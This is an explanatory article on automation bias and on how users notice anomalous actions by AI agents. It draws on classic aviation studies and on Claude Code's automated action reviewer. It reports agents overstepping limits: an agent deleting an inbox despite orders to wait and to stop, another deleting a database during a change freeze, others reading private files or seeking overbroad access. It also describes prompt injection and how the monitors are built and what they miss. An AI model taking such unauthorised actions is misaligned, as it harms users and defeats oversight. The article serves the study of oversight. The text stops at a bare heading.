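# Automation bias and how users detect anomalous actions by AI agents

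## What it means to notice an AI agent's unusual action

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. Researchers have long studied how people supervise machines in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Anyone who uses an AI agent now faces the same problem. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through a website. The person who set the task is usually expected to notice when an action goes wrong. An incident from February 2026 shows what that can involve.

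### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on her Mac mini and instructed through a chat app. For weeks it handled a small test inbox well. Yue then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email anyway (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, Fortune).

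Yue saw a chat thread filling up with terminal commands. Willison (2026), a blogger on software and AI, reproduced her post with a description of her screenshot. Some of the commands had comments in plain English, including "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 PM Yue asked the agent what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. She had noticed the problem while it was still happening, though the screenshot doesn't show when the first deletion happened.

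The size of the loss is uncertain. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent told Yue it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to a message quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a conversation with a summary once the conversation is too long for the language model to take in at once. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it said yes, but she had restated the instruction in her question, so the answer is weak evidence against her explanation.

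Yue's three orders to stop had no effect, probably because OpenClaw passed them to the model as further conversation. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" message. The program itself halts the run when that word arrives alone, but Yue had used other words. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for test version 2026.2.24 fit this explanation. The developers added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of messages that halt a run. The notes do not mention Yue, so the connection is an inference. OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists all three of her phrases. Most other messages sent during a run still go to the model by default, which receives them at its next step.

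### Which actions count as anomalous

An agent's action is anomalous if it departs from what the user asked for or would accept, whether or not it does harm. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent archives several and deletes a few on its own. When she checks, she finds that it deleted only promotions. She lost nothing she wanted, but the action was still anomalous because the agent made a decision she had kept for herself.

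Zhang and colleagues make the idea testable by writing each task in three parts: the user's instruction, a set of criteria for completing it, and a set of actions that fall outside the task. A run is out of bounds if it includes any action from the last set, even if the agent also finishes the job. The boundary can still be hard to draw. In one task, the user asks the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and the AI agent also sends the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator classified this as out of bounds, but the AI model used to judge the runs did not.

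Anomalous actions come in several kinds, which can overlap. The clearest kind is going beyond the task. In the same tests, a user asked for one target figure from the agent's workspace, but the agent, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, searched the home directory outside that workspace and read a private finance file.

Destroying data is the kind of unusual action that makes the news. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of 695 documented incidents, that the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

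An agent can also disclose data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent can consult a programming forum about an error. In a test run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code there from the user's account, then reported the correct fix to the user.

Agents sometimes obey instructions planted in material they read. For example, an agent might open a web page to compare prices and find text telling it to email the user's address book to a stranger. The model receives that text through the same channel as the rest of the page and may act on it. Futurism's *Safety Last* describes a related case that involved no hidden text. An OpenAI researcher claimed to have lost $450,000 when an OpenClaw agent gave its cryptocurrency tokens to someone who begged for them on X.

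The last case is a silent defect, an error that produces no visible sign of failure. For example, an agent totals a year of expenses but skips the rows for March, then delivers a neat spreadsheet. Every command the agent ran might look ordinary, so a user watching for dangerous commands would have nothing to react to.

### Trust and the errors that follow from it

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, an agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend, its closing message reads "booked", and the user never opens the confirmation. A commission error is following or approving a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, a user allows an agent to delete a folder even though the request on the screen plainly names the wrong one.

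Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failures warrant. If an agent has sent a message to the wrong person twice this month and its user still lets it send messages without reading them first, the user is complacent. A user who rarely checks an agent is not necessarily complacent if the agent rarely fails and its work is easy to redo. Judging complacency therefore requires knowing how often the agent fails and how serious the failures are, as well as how often the user checks.

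Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. A user with calibrated trust might let an agent rename holiday photos unattended but check every email it drafts to a client. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the closely related term "appropriate reliance" to mean intervening on a system's errors while trusting it where it works well.

Yue's mistake seems better described as miscalibrated trust than as complacence, which is how Tom's Hardware explained it. She said she "got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox". Her trust may have matched the workflow's record on that inbox, but weeks of success there were little evidence of how it would handle a mailbox large enough to trigger compaction, a failure that could not show up in the small one.

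### Where a user can see what an agent does

A user can learn about an agent's actions in six main places, though few products offer all of them in the same form.

| Place | When it appears | What the user can find there |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work starts | The steps the agent proposes, from which it may later depart |
| Permission prompt | Before a single action | A request to allow or refuse that action |
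| Live view | During the work | Commands, clicks or pages as they happen |
| Action log | During the work or afterwards | The record of the agent's steps, which many papers call a trace |
| Final summary | After the work | The agent's own account of what it did |
| Changed files | After the work | The result itself, without the steps that led to it |

The user sees only the plan and the permission prompt before the agent acts. Yue had in effect asked for both when she asked for a list of suggestions and a chance to approve it, but she got neither. The commands in her chat thread gave her a live view of the agent's actions. Other users may not see as much because, according to OpenClaw's help page, most tool messages appear in the chat only when the user has switched on a more detailed display mode.

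A permission prompt does not always show the whole action. The release notes for the version of OpenClaw that extended its stop phrases also describe a security fix. For certain nested commands, the approval text could leave out part of what the computer would run, so even a user who read it carefully could approve one thing while the computer ran another. The developers changed the prompt to display the full command.

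### The chain from display to intervention

A user can stop an anomalous action only if the product shows it and the user then looks, recognises the action as wrong, and acts in time. Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and add that intervention requires enough understanding to see that something needs doing and enough control to do it.

Because each step depends on the one before, the chance of success is a product:

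P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(looks, if shown) × P(recognises, if looking) × P(acts in time, if recognised)

With made-up values of 0.9 for every step, the result is about 0.66, so a system that looks strong at each step would still let about a third of anomalous actions through. The formula also shows why improving one step may achieve little. If the approval text omits the dangerous half of a command, training users to read more closely won't help them notice that half.

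The chain failed at a different step in each of the cases above. Yue saw the commands, read them and knew they were wrong within about a minute of her first question, but it failed at the last step because her messages did not stop the agent. The Replit founder learned of the deletion too late to prevent it. In the expenses example, the user looks directly at the open spreadsheet but notices nothing wrong.

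How much time a user has to notice an unusual action depends on whether it can be reversed. An archived email is easy to move back to the inbox. A user can delete a forum post within the hour, but somebody may have copied the code in it by then. Wang and colleagues found that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the agent is set up, particularly on how much it does between points of user involvement. Users of the same model can therefore have anywhere from no time to ample time.

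Experiments on detection need a way to score users' judgements. A hit is an anomalous action that the user flags as wrong, a miss is an anomalous action that the user doesn't flag, and a false alarm is an acceptable action that the user flags. If 4 of an agent's 200 actions are anomalous, a user who flags 3 of those 4 and 10 of the 196 acceptable ones has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of about 5%. Both rates are necessary because a user who rejected every action would have a perfect hit rate but get no work done. In this example, 10 of the user's 13 flags are false alarms, even though the user judges rather well, because anomalous actions are rare. Their rarity can also affect how many of them people miss.

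A hit in this sense covers recognition only. Yue's case counts as a hit, and she still lost control of her inbox.

### How often agents exceed their authority in tests

The best recent figure for how often agents exceed their authority comes from an October 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond a user's instruction and expanded them into 286 tasks, in settings from travel to healthcare. They ran every task with four AI models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an action outside their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst.

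Among runs in which the agent completed the task, 19.1% contained an unauthorised action, almost exactly the overall rate, so users can't tell from a completed task whether the agent stayed within bounds. Over a third of the runs with an unauthorised action came from tasks in which that action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, so no such harm would prompt a user to investigate. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious text.

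Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. Their design does not support so broad a conclusion. They built the tasks from known failures and gave each one a pressure that might push an agent to exceed its authorisation, but much everyday work contains no such pressure. They also deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, where a real workplace might block it with access controls. A second AI model played the user, with instructions not to monitor the agent and to reply only when contacted.

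That simulated user also differs from a real one because its script requires it to refuse any unauthorised action the agent proposes, so it is not supposed to make commission errors. Runs in which the agent consulted it before finishing had a lower rate of overstepping (14.0% against 21.6%), but a tired or trusting person might have approved some of the same requests. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone concludes that consulting the user caused the lower rate.

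Other features of the test could make the 19.2% figure too low. The scoring counts only the forbidden actions written into each task in advance, so an agent that did something else nobody had asked for would pass. The test also limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, which is too short to reveal failures that build up over days.

The figure also describes runs, while a user who answers permission prompts or reads a log judges single actions. If a typical run had 20 actions, and each bad run contained just one that was out of bounds, a rate of 19.2% of runs would be slightly under 1% of actions. The count of 20 is only illustrative, but the rate per action is lower than the rate per run, so even in a test designed to provoke overstepping, a user would mostly see the agent doing as it was told. Estimating the rate in daily use would require a random sample of ordinary runs, with the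 users themselves saying what they would have accepted. Collections of incidents like the one Wang and colleagues analysed cannot be used to estimate it, because they don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

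## Earlier research on trust in automation and missed errors

People who supervise a system that nearly always works tend to watch it less closely over time. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that this makes them miss failures. Forty people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

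Parasuraman and colleagues had some participants work with a routine that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and others with one whose reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. When participants also had other tasks to do, those with the constant routine detected substantially fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those with the changing one. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability changed, so the failures were easy enough to see.

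The drop in detection does not by itself prove complacency, since checking a reliable display only now and then can be sensible.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) studied professional pilots who flew "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In a simulator, the pilots flew scenarios that contained planned opportunities for omission and commission errors.

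Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known event in this line of work, a false engine fire alert during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system falsely reported a fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

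The pilots' questionnaire answers and memories both count against defending the shutdown as a precaution, on the grounds that losing a healthy engine is less serious than ignoring a real fire. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) recounts that pilots in the 1998 study and a 2001 follow-up "remembered" several indicators that had confirmed the fire, and justified the shutdown by them, although those indicators had not been present. Users who are asked afterwards why they approved an agent's action may likewise sincerely describe evidence they never saw.

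More experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to automation bias, according to *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a 2012 review by Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu. The review also cites a 1994 study by Riley in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying on automated systems that had failed.

### The same events with and without an aid

The false fire alert could not show whether automation makes people less vigilant, because pilots without an alerting system had no false alert to follow. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick addressed this in 1999 by giving the same events to two groups, only one of which had an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

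Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed marked points on a map, and watched for any of four gauges to enter a red zone. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six.

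Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. These averages match the published rates of 41% and 3% given in Aviation Today. The scoring was lenient because any response, even pressing the wrong button, counted as noticing the event. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, or about 65% of the time, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student made none of these commission errors, and nearly a quarter made all six.

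Yet the students with the aid did better overall. Skitka's averages make it possible to work out where they gained and where they lost:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events with no prompt or a wrong one (by subtraction) | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and cost them about six on the faulty ones. Per event, that is a gain of 0.127 when the aid was right and a loss of 0.516 when it was not. If f is the share of faulty events, the two cancel out when

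(1 − f) × 0.127 = f × 0.516

which gives f ≈ 0.20. If people kept behaving in the same way, the aid would go on helping until it failed on about one event in five. This counts every event as equally important. With 12 faulty events in 100, as in the experiment, the advantage disappears once an error on a faulty event costs more than about 1.8 times as much as an error on an ordinary one. For a user whose agent could delete a database, that threshold is very low.

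The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It gave notice of 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. According to Skitka's table of correlations, students made fewer errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often, although a summary sentence in her report gives the opposite relation. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. So what people say about a system's reliability is a poor guide to how much they will rely on it, and a survey in which users call an agent fallible wouldn't show that they check it.

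### Attention as the common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on how people allocate attention. Researchers had tended to treat complacency as a monitoring problem and automation bias as a decision-making problem.

Their model describes a person who has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. How readily that person leaves the automated task to the system depends on their own attitudes, how reliable and consistent the system has been, and how much other work they have. When the system is reliable and other work is pressing, the person pays less attention to the raw information, such as the gauges. If the system then fails to detect a fault, the person misses it too, which is an omission error. If the system gives a wrong instruction, the person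 may make a commission error by following it, either without looking at the gauges or after looking at them without taking in what they show.

The model also includes feedback. Most lapses of attention do no harm because the system was right anyway, so each uneventful period makes the next lapse more likely. A failure that the person notices makes the next lapse less likely, but such failures are rare in a good system. This fits the 1993 finding that frequent swings in reliability kept people alert.

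Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give an example from driving. In the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system and wrote in an email that he "got so comfortable under Autopilot" that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The driver who died in the crash had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Both accounts are anecdotes, but in each the system seemed to be working and the driver had something more interesting to do.

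Attention does not fully explain the results of Skitka's experiment. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it did not. They also found the work just as difficult as the students without the aid did. Perhaps they did not direct their spare attention to anything in particular.

Skitka's report also gives two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the contrary evidence, or they may see it and give it less weight than the machine's advice. It is hard to tell from the errors alone which of these happened. In a permission prompt, putting the relevant facts next to the "allow" button should help users who would not otherwise look for them, but it would do much less for users who see the facts and assume the agent knows better.

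### What training, accountability and a second person changed

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They add that both problems affect experts and beginners, and that automation bias also occurs in teams. The results of individual experiments are a little more encouraging, at least for commission errors.

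In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly the simulator in 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In training, one group of crews learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they must. A third group learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

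Only the training about the errors themselves reduced commission errors. Crews with that training made 2.59 out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 for crews told they could check and 3.31 for crews told they must. That is about a third fewer than with the ordinary training, but these crews still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. No kind of training reduced omission errors. The "Verify" label had no measurable effect on either kind of error, which is discouraging for products that rely on a standing reminder that AI can make mistakes.

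The second crew member did not help either. Across all conditions, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so an effective second monitor should have clearly reduced the misses. This may be partly because the co-pilot had to solve multiplication problems as well as monitor the displays. People also tend to make less effort when they share responsibility for a task, and each student may have left the checking to the other or to the aid. Skitka notes that a related study with professional two-pilot crews also found automation bias, though it had no single pilots for comparison.

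Accountability reduced errors among students, but externally imposed accountability had no significant effect on pilots. In a 2000 study that Mosier and colleagues summarise in their 2012 review, students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked more and made fewer errors of both kinds, without responding more slowly. In the 1998 study, researchers told one group of airline pilots that they would monitor their use of the automation and ask them to justify it in an interview. They told the other group that the data-collection computer had broken down, switched off the observers' monitors and turned the camera away. The two groups did not differ significantly.

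Pilots who reported feeling more accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer omission errors. Mosier and colleagues conclude that accountability has to be internalised to work. That may be right, but careful pilots might both check more and feel more accountable, in which case encouraging the feeling would change little. An employer who tells staff they are responsible for whatever their AI agents do is imposing accountability from outside.

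Letting people experience failures seems more promising. In a 2008 study cited in the 2012 review, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who met an automation failure during training were less complacent than people who had only been told that the system was imperfect. In an experiment that Mosier describes, pilots checked more information and took longer over a diagnosis when indicators conflicted, but under time pressure they searched less thoroughly and their diagnoses were less accurate.

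### Where trust comes from, and how people lose it

The students in these experiments relied on the aid from the start, before they had evidence that it was reliable. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues attributed this kind of reliance to an expectation that machines are nearly perfect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), they asked people to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with help from an automated detector. Participants trusted the detector at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. An explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted. This is a concern with AI agents, which can produce a plausible explanation of any mistake within seconds.

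*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (in their sense, a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. People can base trust on how well the system has performed, how it works, or what its designers intended it for. Besides calibration, Lee and See use resolution and specificity to judge how well trust fits a system. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A user has poor resolution if they trust an agent that fails once in ten tasks as much as one that fails once in a thousand. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

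Summer Yue's trust lacked specificity when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one. Trust can also carry over between products. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car brought a baseline of trust to other systems that might be less capable. Someone who switches AI agents could do the same.

Experiments on forecasting seem to show the opposite. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, and paid them according to the accuracy of the forecasts. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They forgave the human for similar or larger errors.

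These findings are compatible with Dzindolet's. If people expect a machine to be nearly perfect, they lose more trust in it after one visible mistake than they would in a person. But participants in the forecasting experiments learned the right answers, so they knew when the model had erred, whereas an agent's user often doesn't know. Users have no reason to lose trust over a spreadsheet error they haven't noticed, yet a harmless but obvious mistake, such as a badly worded email draft, might lead them to abandon an agent that was doing good work elsewhere. Algorithm aversion therefore does little to protect users from errors they don't notice.

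### Teachers who believed an AI had set the grade

Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos isolated the effect of believing that an AI, rather than a person, had done a piece of work. They showed more than 1,300 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a grade that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, and told them at random that either a fellow teacher or an AI system had assigned the grade. Their paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, and Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* summarises the results.

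Teachers corrected overly lenient grades at similar rates whichever source they thought the grades came from. When a grade was too harsh, they were substantially less likely to correct it if they thought it came from an AI. The university reports that this effect widened the "grading fairness gap" by 22%, which does not mean that teachers made 22% fewer corrections. Megalokonomou interprets the result to mean that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. General trust in AI can't fully explain the result, because it would have made teachers less likely to correct lenient grades too.

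The result strengthens the case that people sometimes discount evidence they have in front of them. The teachers had the student's work, the grade and the professional knowledge to compare the two. They weren't doing another task at the same time, and they had no history with the system that could have made them complacent. The label's effect on their answers is hard to explain by divided attention alone.

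Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Among the pilots, by contrast, the most experienced showed the most bias, so neither seniority nor technical confidence looks like a reliable safeguard. Because age and education can't be randomly assigned, other differences between the teachers may explain this pattern. Monash Business School extends the finding to lesson planning, feedback and administrative work, but the experiment tested only grading.

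### What carries over to AI agents

The conditions that produced missed failures in 1993 are common when people use agents. People delegate a task largely so they can do something else, and a good agent can work without trouble for weeks. The finding that a "Verify" label and a second person changed nothing also matters, because both are inexpensive measures that a company might adopt without testing.

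The percentages are harder to apply to AI agents. Students without an aid missed only 3% of the critical events, so anyone who looked at the right gauge almost always recognised the problem, and the experiment in effect measured how often people looked. A user who does look at an agent's actions may see a long shell command, or a web form filled in with plausible details, and have no idea whether it is wrong. Users also usually have no equivalent of the gauges, which the experimenters had guaranteed to be accurate. The agent writes the final summary of its own work, and checking the files themselves can take as long as doing the task.

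The balance between omission and commission errors changes as well. Skitka's aid could only advise, so a wrong instruction had no effect until a student pressed the button. An agent that runs without asking can complete a wrong action by itself, and the user's only possible error is then to miss it. Commission errors remain possible wherever the product asks for approval, and some research on cockpit displays may be relevant there. A 2012 review by Mosier and colleagues describes a study in which Sarter and Schroeder compared two displays for pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One showed the state of the icing, and the other told the pilot what to do. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, both left pilots worse off than having no display, and the one that told pilots what to do harmed performance more. A permission prompt that shows only a proposed action is more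 like that display than the one that showed the icing.

Participants in the earlier studies also supervised a single system whose possible failures they knew. The experimenters told them beforehand that the aid might give no prompt or a wrong one, and the most effective training in Skitka's experiments depended on naming those errors in advance. An AI agent can read a private file, post code on a forum or lose an instruction when a conversation gets too long, and a later version may fail in some other way. Training could still teach users about the failures developers have recorded, but it is less clear how it would prepare them for a kind of failure nobody has described, or how an experimenter could measure whether it had.

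## The view that automated checks should replace approval by users

If people stop checking a system that nearly always works, and neither reminders nor a second crew member gets them to start again, a company might decide to stop asking for their approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in August 2026 with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. By default, Claude Code had asked for approval before changing a file or running a command. From 14 August, new sessions on most subscription plans started in auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode.

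In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic argues that the automated check stops more dangerous actions than a typical user clicking through prompts. It does not argue that the check can be trusted with everything. Some careful reviewers might well do better than the check, but that would not undermine the argument if most users are less careful.

### What users do with permission prompts

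Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of actions if one in a hundred were anomalous. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Fatigue can't explain this rate, which is higher than that of Claude Code's users.

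Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests, so they do push back when the question seems worth reading. Some of the plan rejections are probably ordinary editing, though, because users also ask for changes by pressing the button that rejects a plan, which is labelled "No, keep planning".

Users' settings provide better evidence, because they show people deliberately removing the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% let a language interpreter such as Python run freely, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside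 OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent approval requests make people less safe, because frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely the practitioners examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time they had and what the action could damage. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

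Without an automated check, many users would realistically have no check at all. This is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, and it doesn't depend on any experiment.

### What the check receives and what it blocks

Claude Code first applies any rules the user has written. A "deny" rule blocks an action, and an "ask" rule brings up a permission prompt even in auto mode. The very broad "allow" rules described above are suspended while auto mode is on. Most read-only actions then go ahead without review, as do most edits to files in the project folder, partly because developers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. The checking model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

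That model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions the agent has taken or proposes to take. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that withholding these makes the checking model harder to mislead, because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action and a web page can contain planted instructions. When the developers tried including the withheld material, the model also did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

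The restriction can keep the checking model from detecting errors. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent moves to cancel job abc123, for example, the checking model can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

By default the check blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the organisation, deploying to a live system, deleting cloud storage in bulk and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by asking for the specific action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives the example of force-pushing, which can overwrite a project's shared history. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Users cannot lift the built-in block on leaking data by giving permission in the conversation.

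Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode stopped it because the role gave far more access than the person had requested. A tired user might have seen a command about billing access and approved it.

In the version that Anthropic described in March, the check had two stages. A quick first pass answered only yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If the answer was to block the action, the model reviewed the same material again and reasoned through the decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

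The second look also let more bad actions through. On 52 real overeager actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% (about nine cases). Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

### When the check hands back to the user

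When the check blocks an action, the agent normally keeps working. It receives a reason for the block and looks for a safer approach, while the user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

Automated checks can leave the user very little to decide. In what Trębacz and colleagues call an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found another way to proceed in four of the seven denied cases, leaving the user three decisions instead of 720.

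Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to push any code until they have reviewed it. The check then blocks actions that would break the limit. But it rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear if compaction removes the message containing it. Summer Yue blamed this failure for the deletion of her email. Anthropic recommends a written "ask" or "deny" rule for any limit that has to last.

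### The study of 1,053 paid testers

To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

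The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, and that testers refused six that the check would have allowed. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

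| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Requiring a person's approval as well would have raised the share stopped by 0.6 percentage points, but it would have meant prompts throughout the session.

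The table also shows that the testers did worse on the commands that the check missed. They refused only six of those 116, about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, about 15%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Many of the commands that the check missed must have looked ordinary to people.

The testers had little to lose because they were working in an environment built for a study. A developer working on their own database has more reason to read a command, and knows the project well enough to spot a wrong file name. But a developer would have to be more than six times as likely as these testers to refuse the command to match the automated check. Familiarity and self-interest might have an effect that large, but the study can't show whether they do. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine did so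 despite being experts in a familiar cockpit.

Each tester also encountered only one planted command. Real users may become more careful after a scare, as people did in the earlier experiments where they experienced a failure during training. But a real user's first dangerous command also comes without warning, and that one command may be enough to lose a database.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fading attention, which fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993. The fall may also partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, because people who click fast get through more prompts in a session and may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose the moment for the swap. Knowing that would help to separate the two explanations.

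Anthropic reports no false alarm rates from this study. In other data, the check's rate of wrong blocks was 0.4%, so indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the 89%.

### Harm in real sessions

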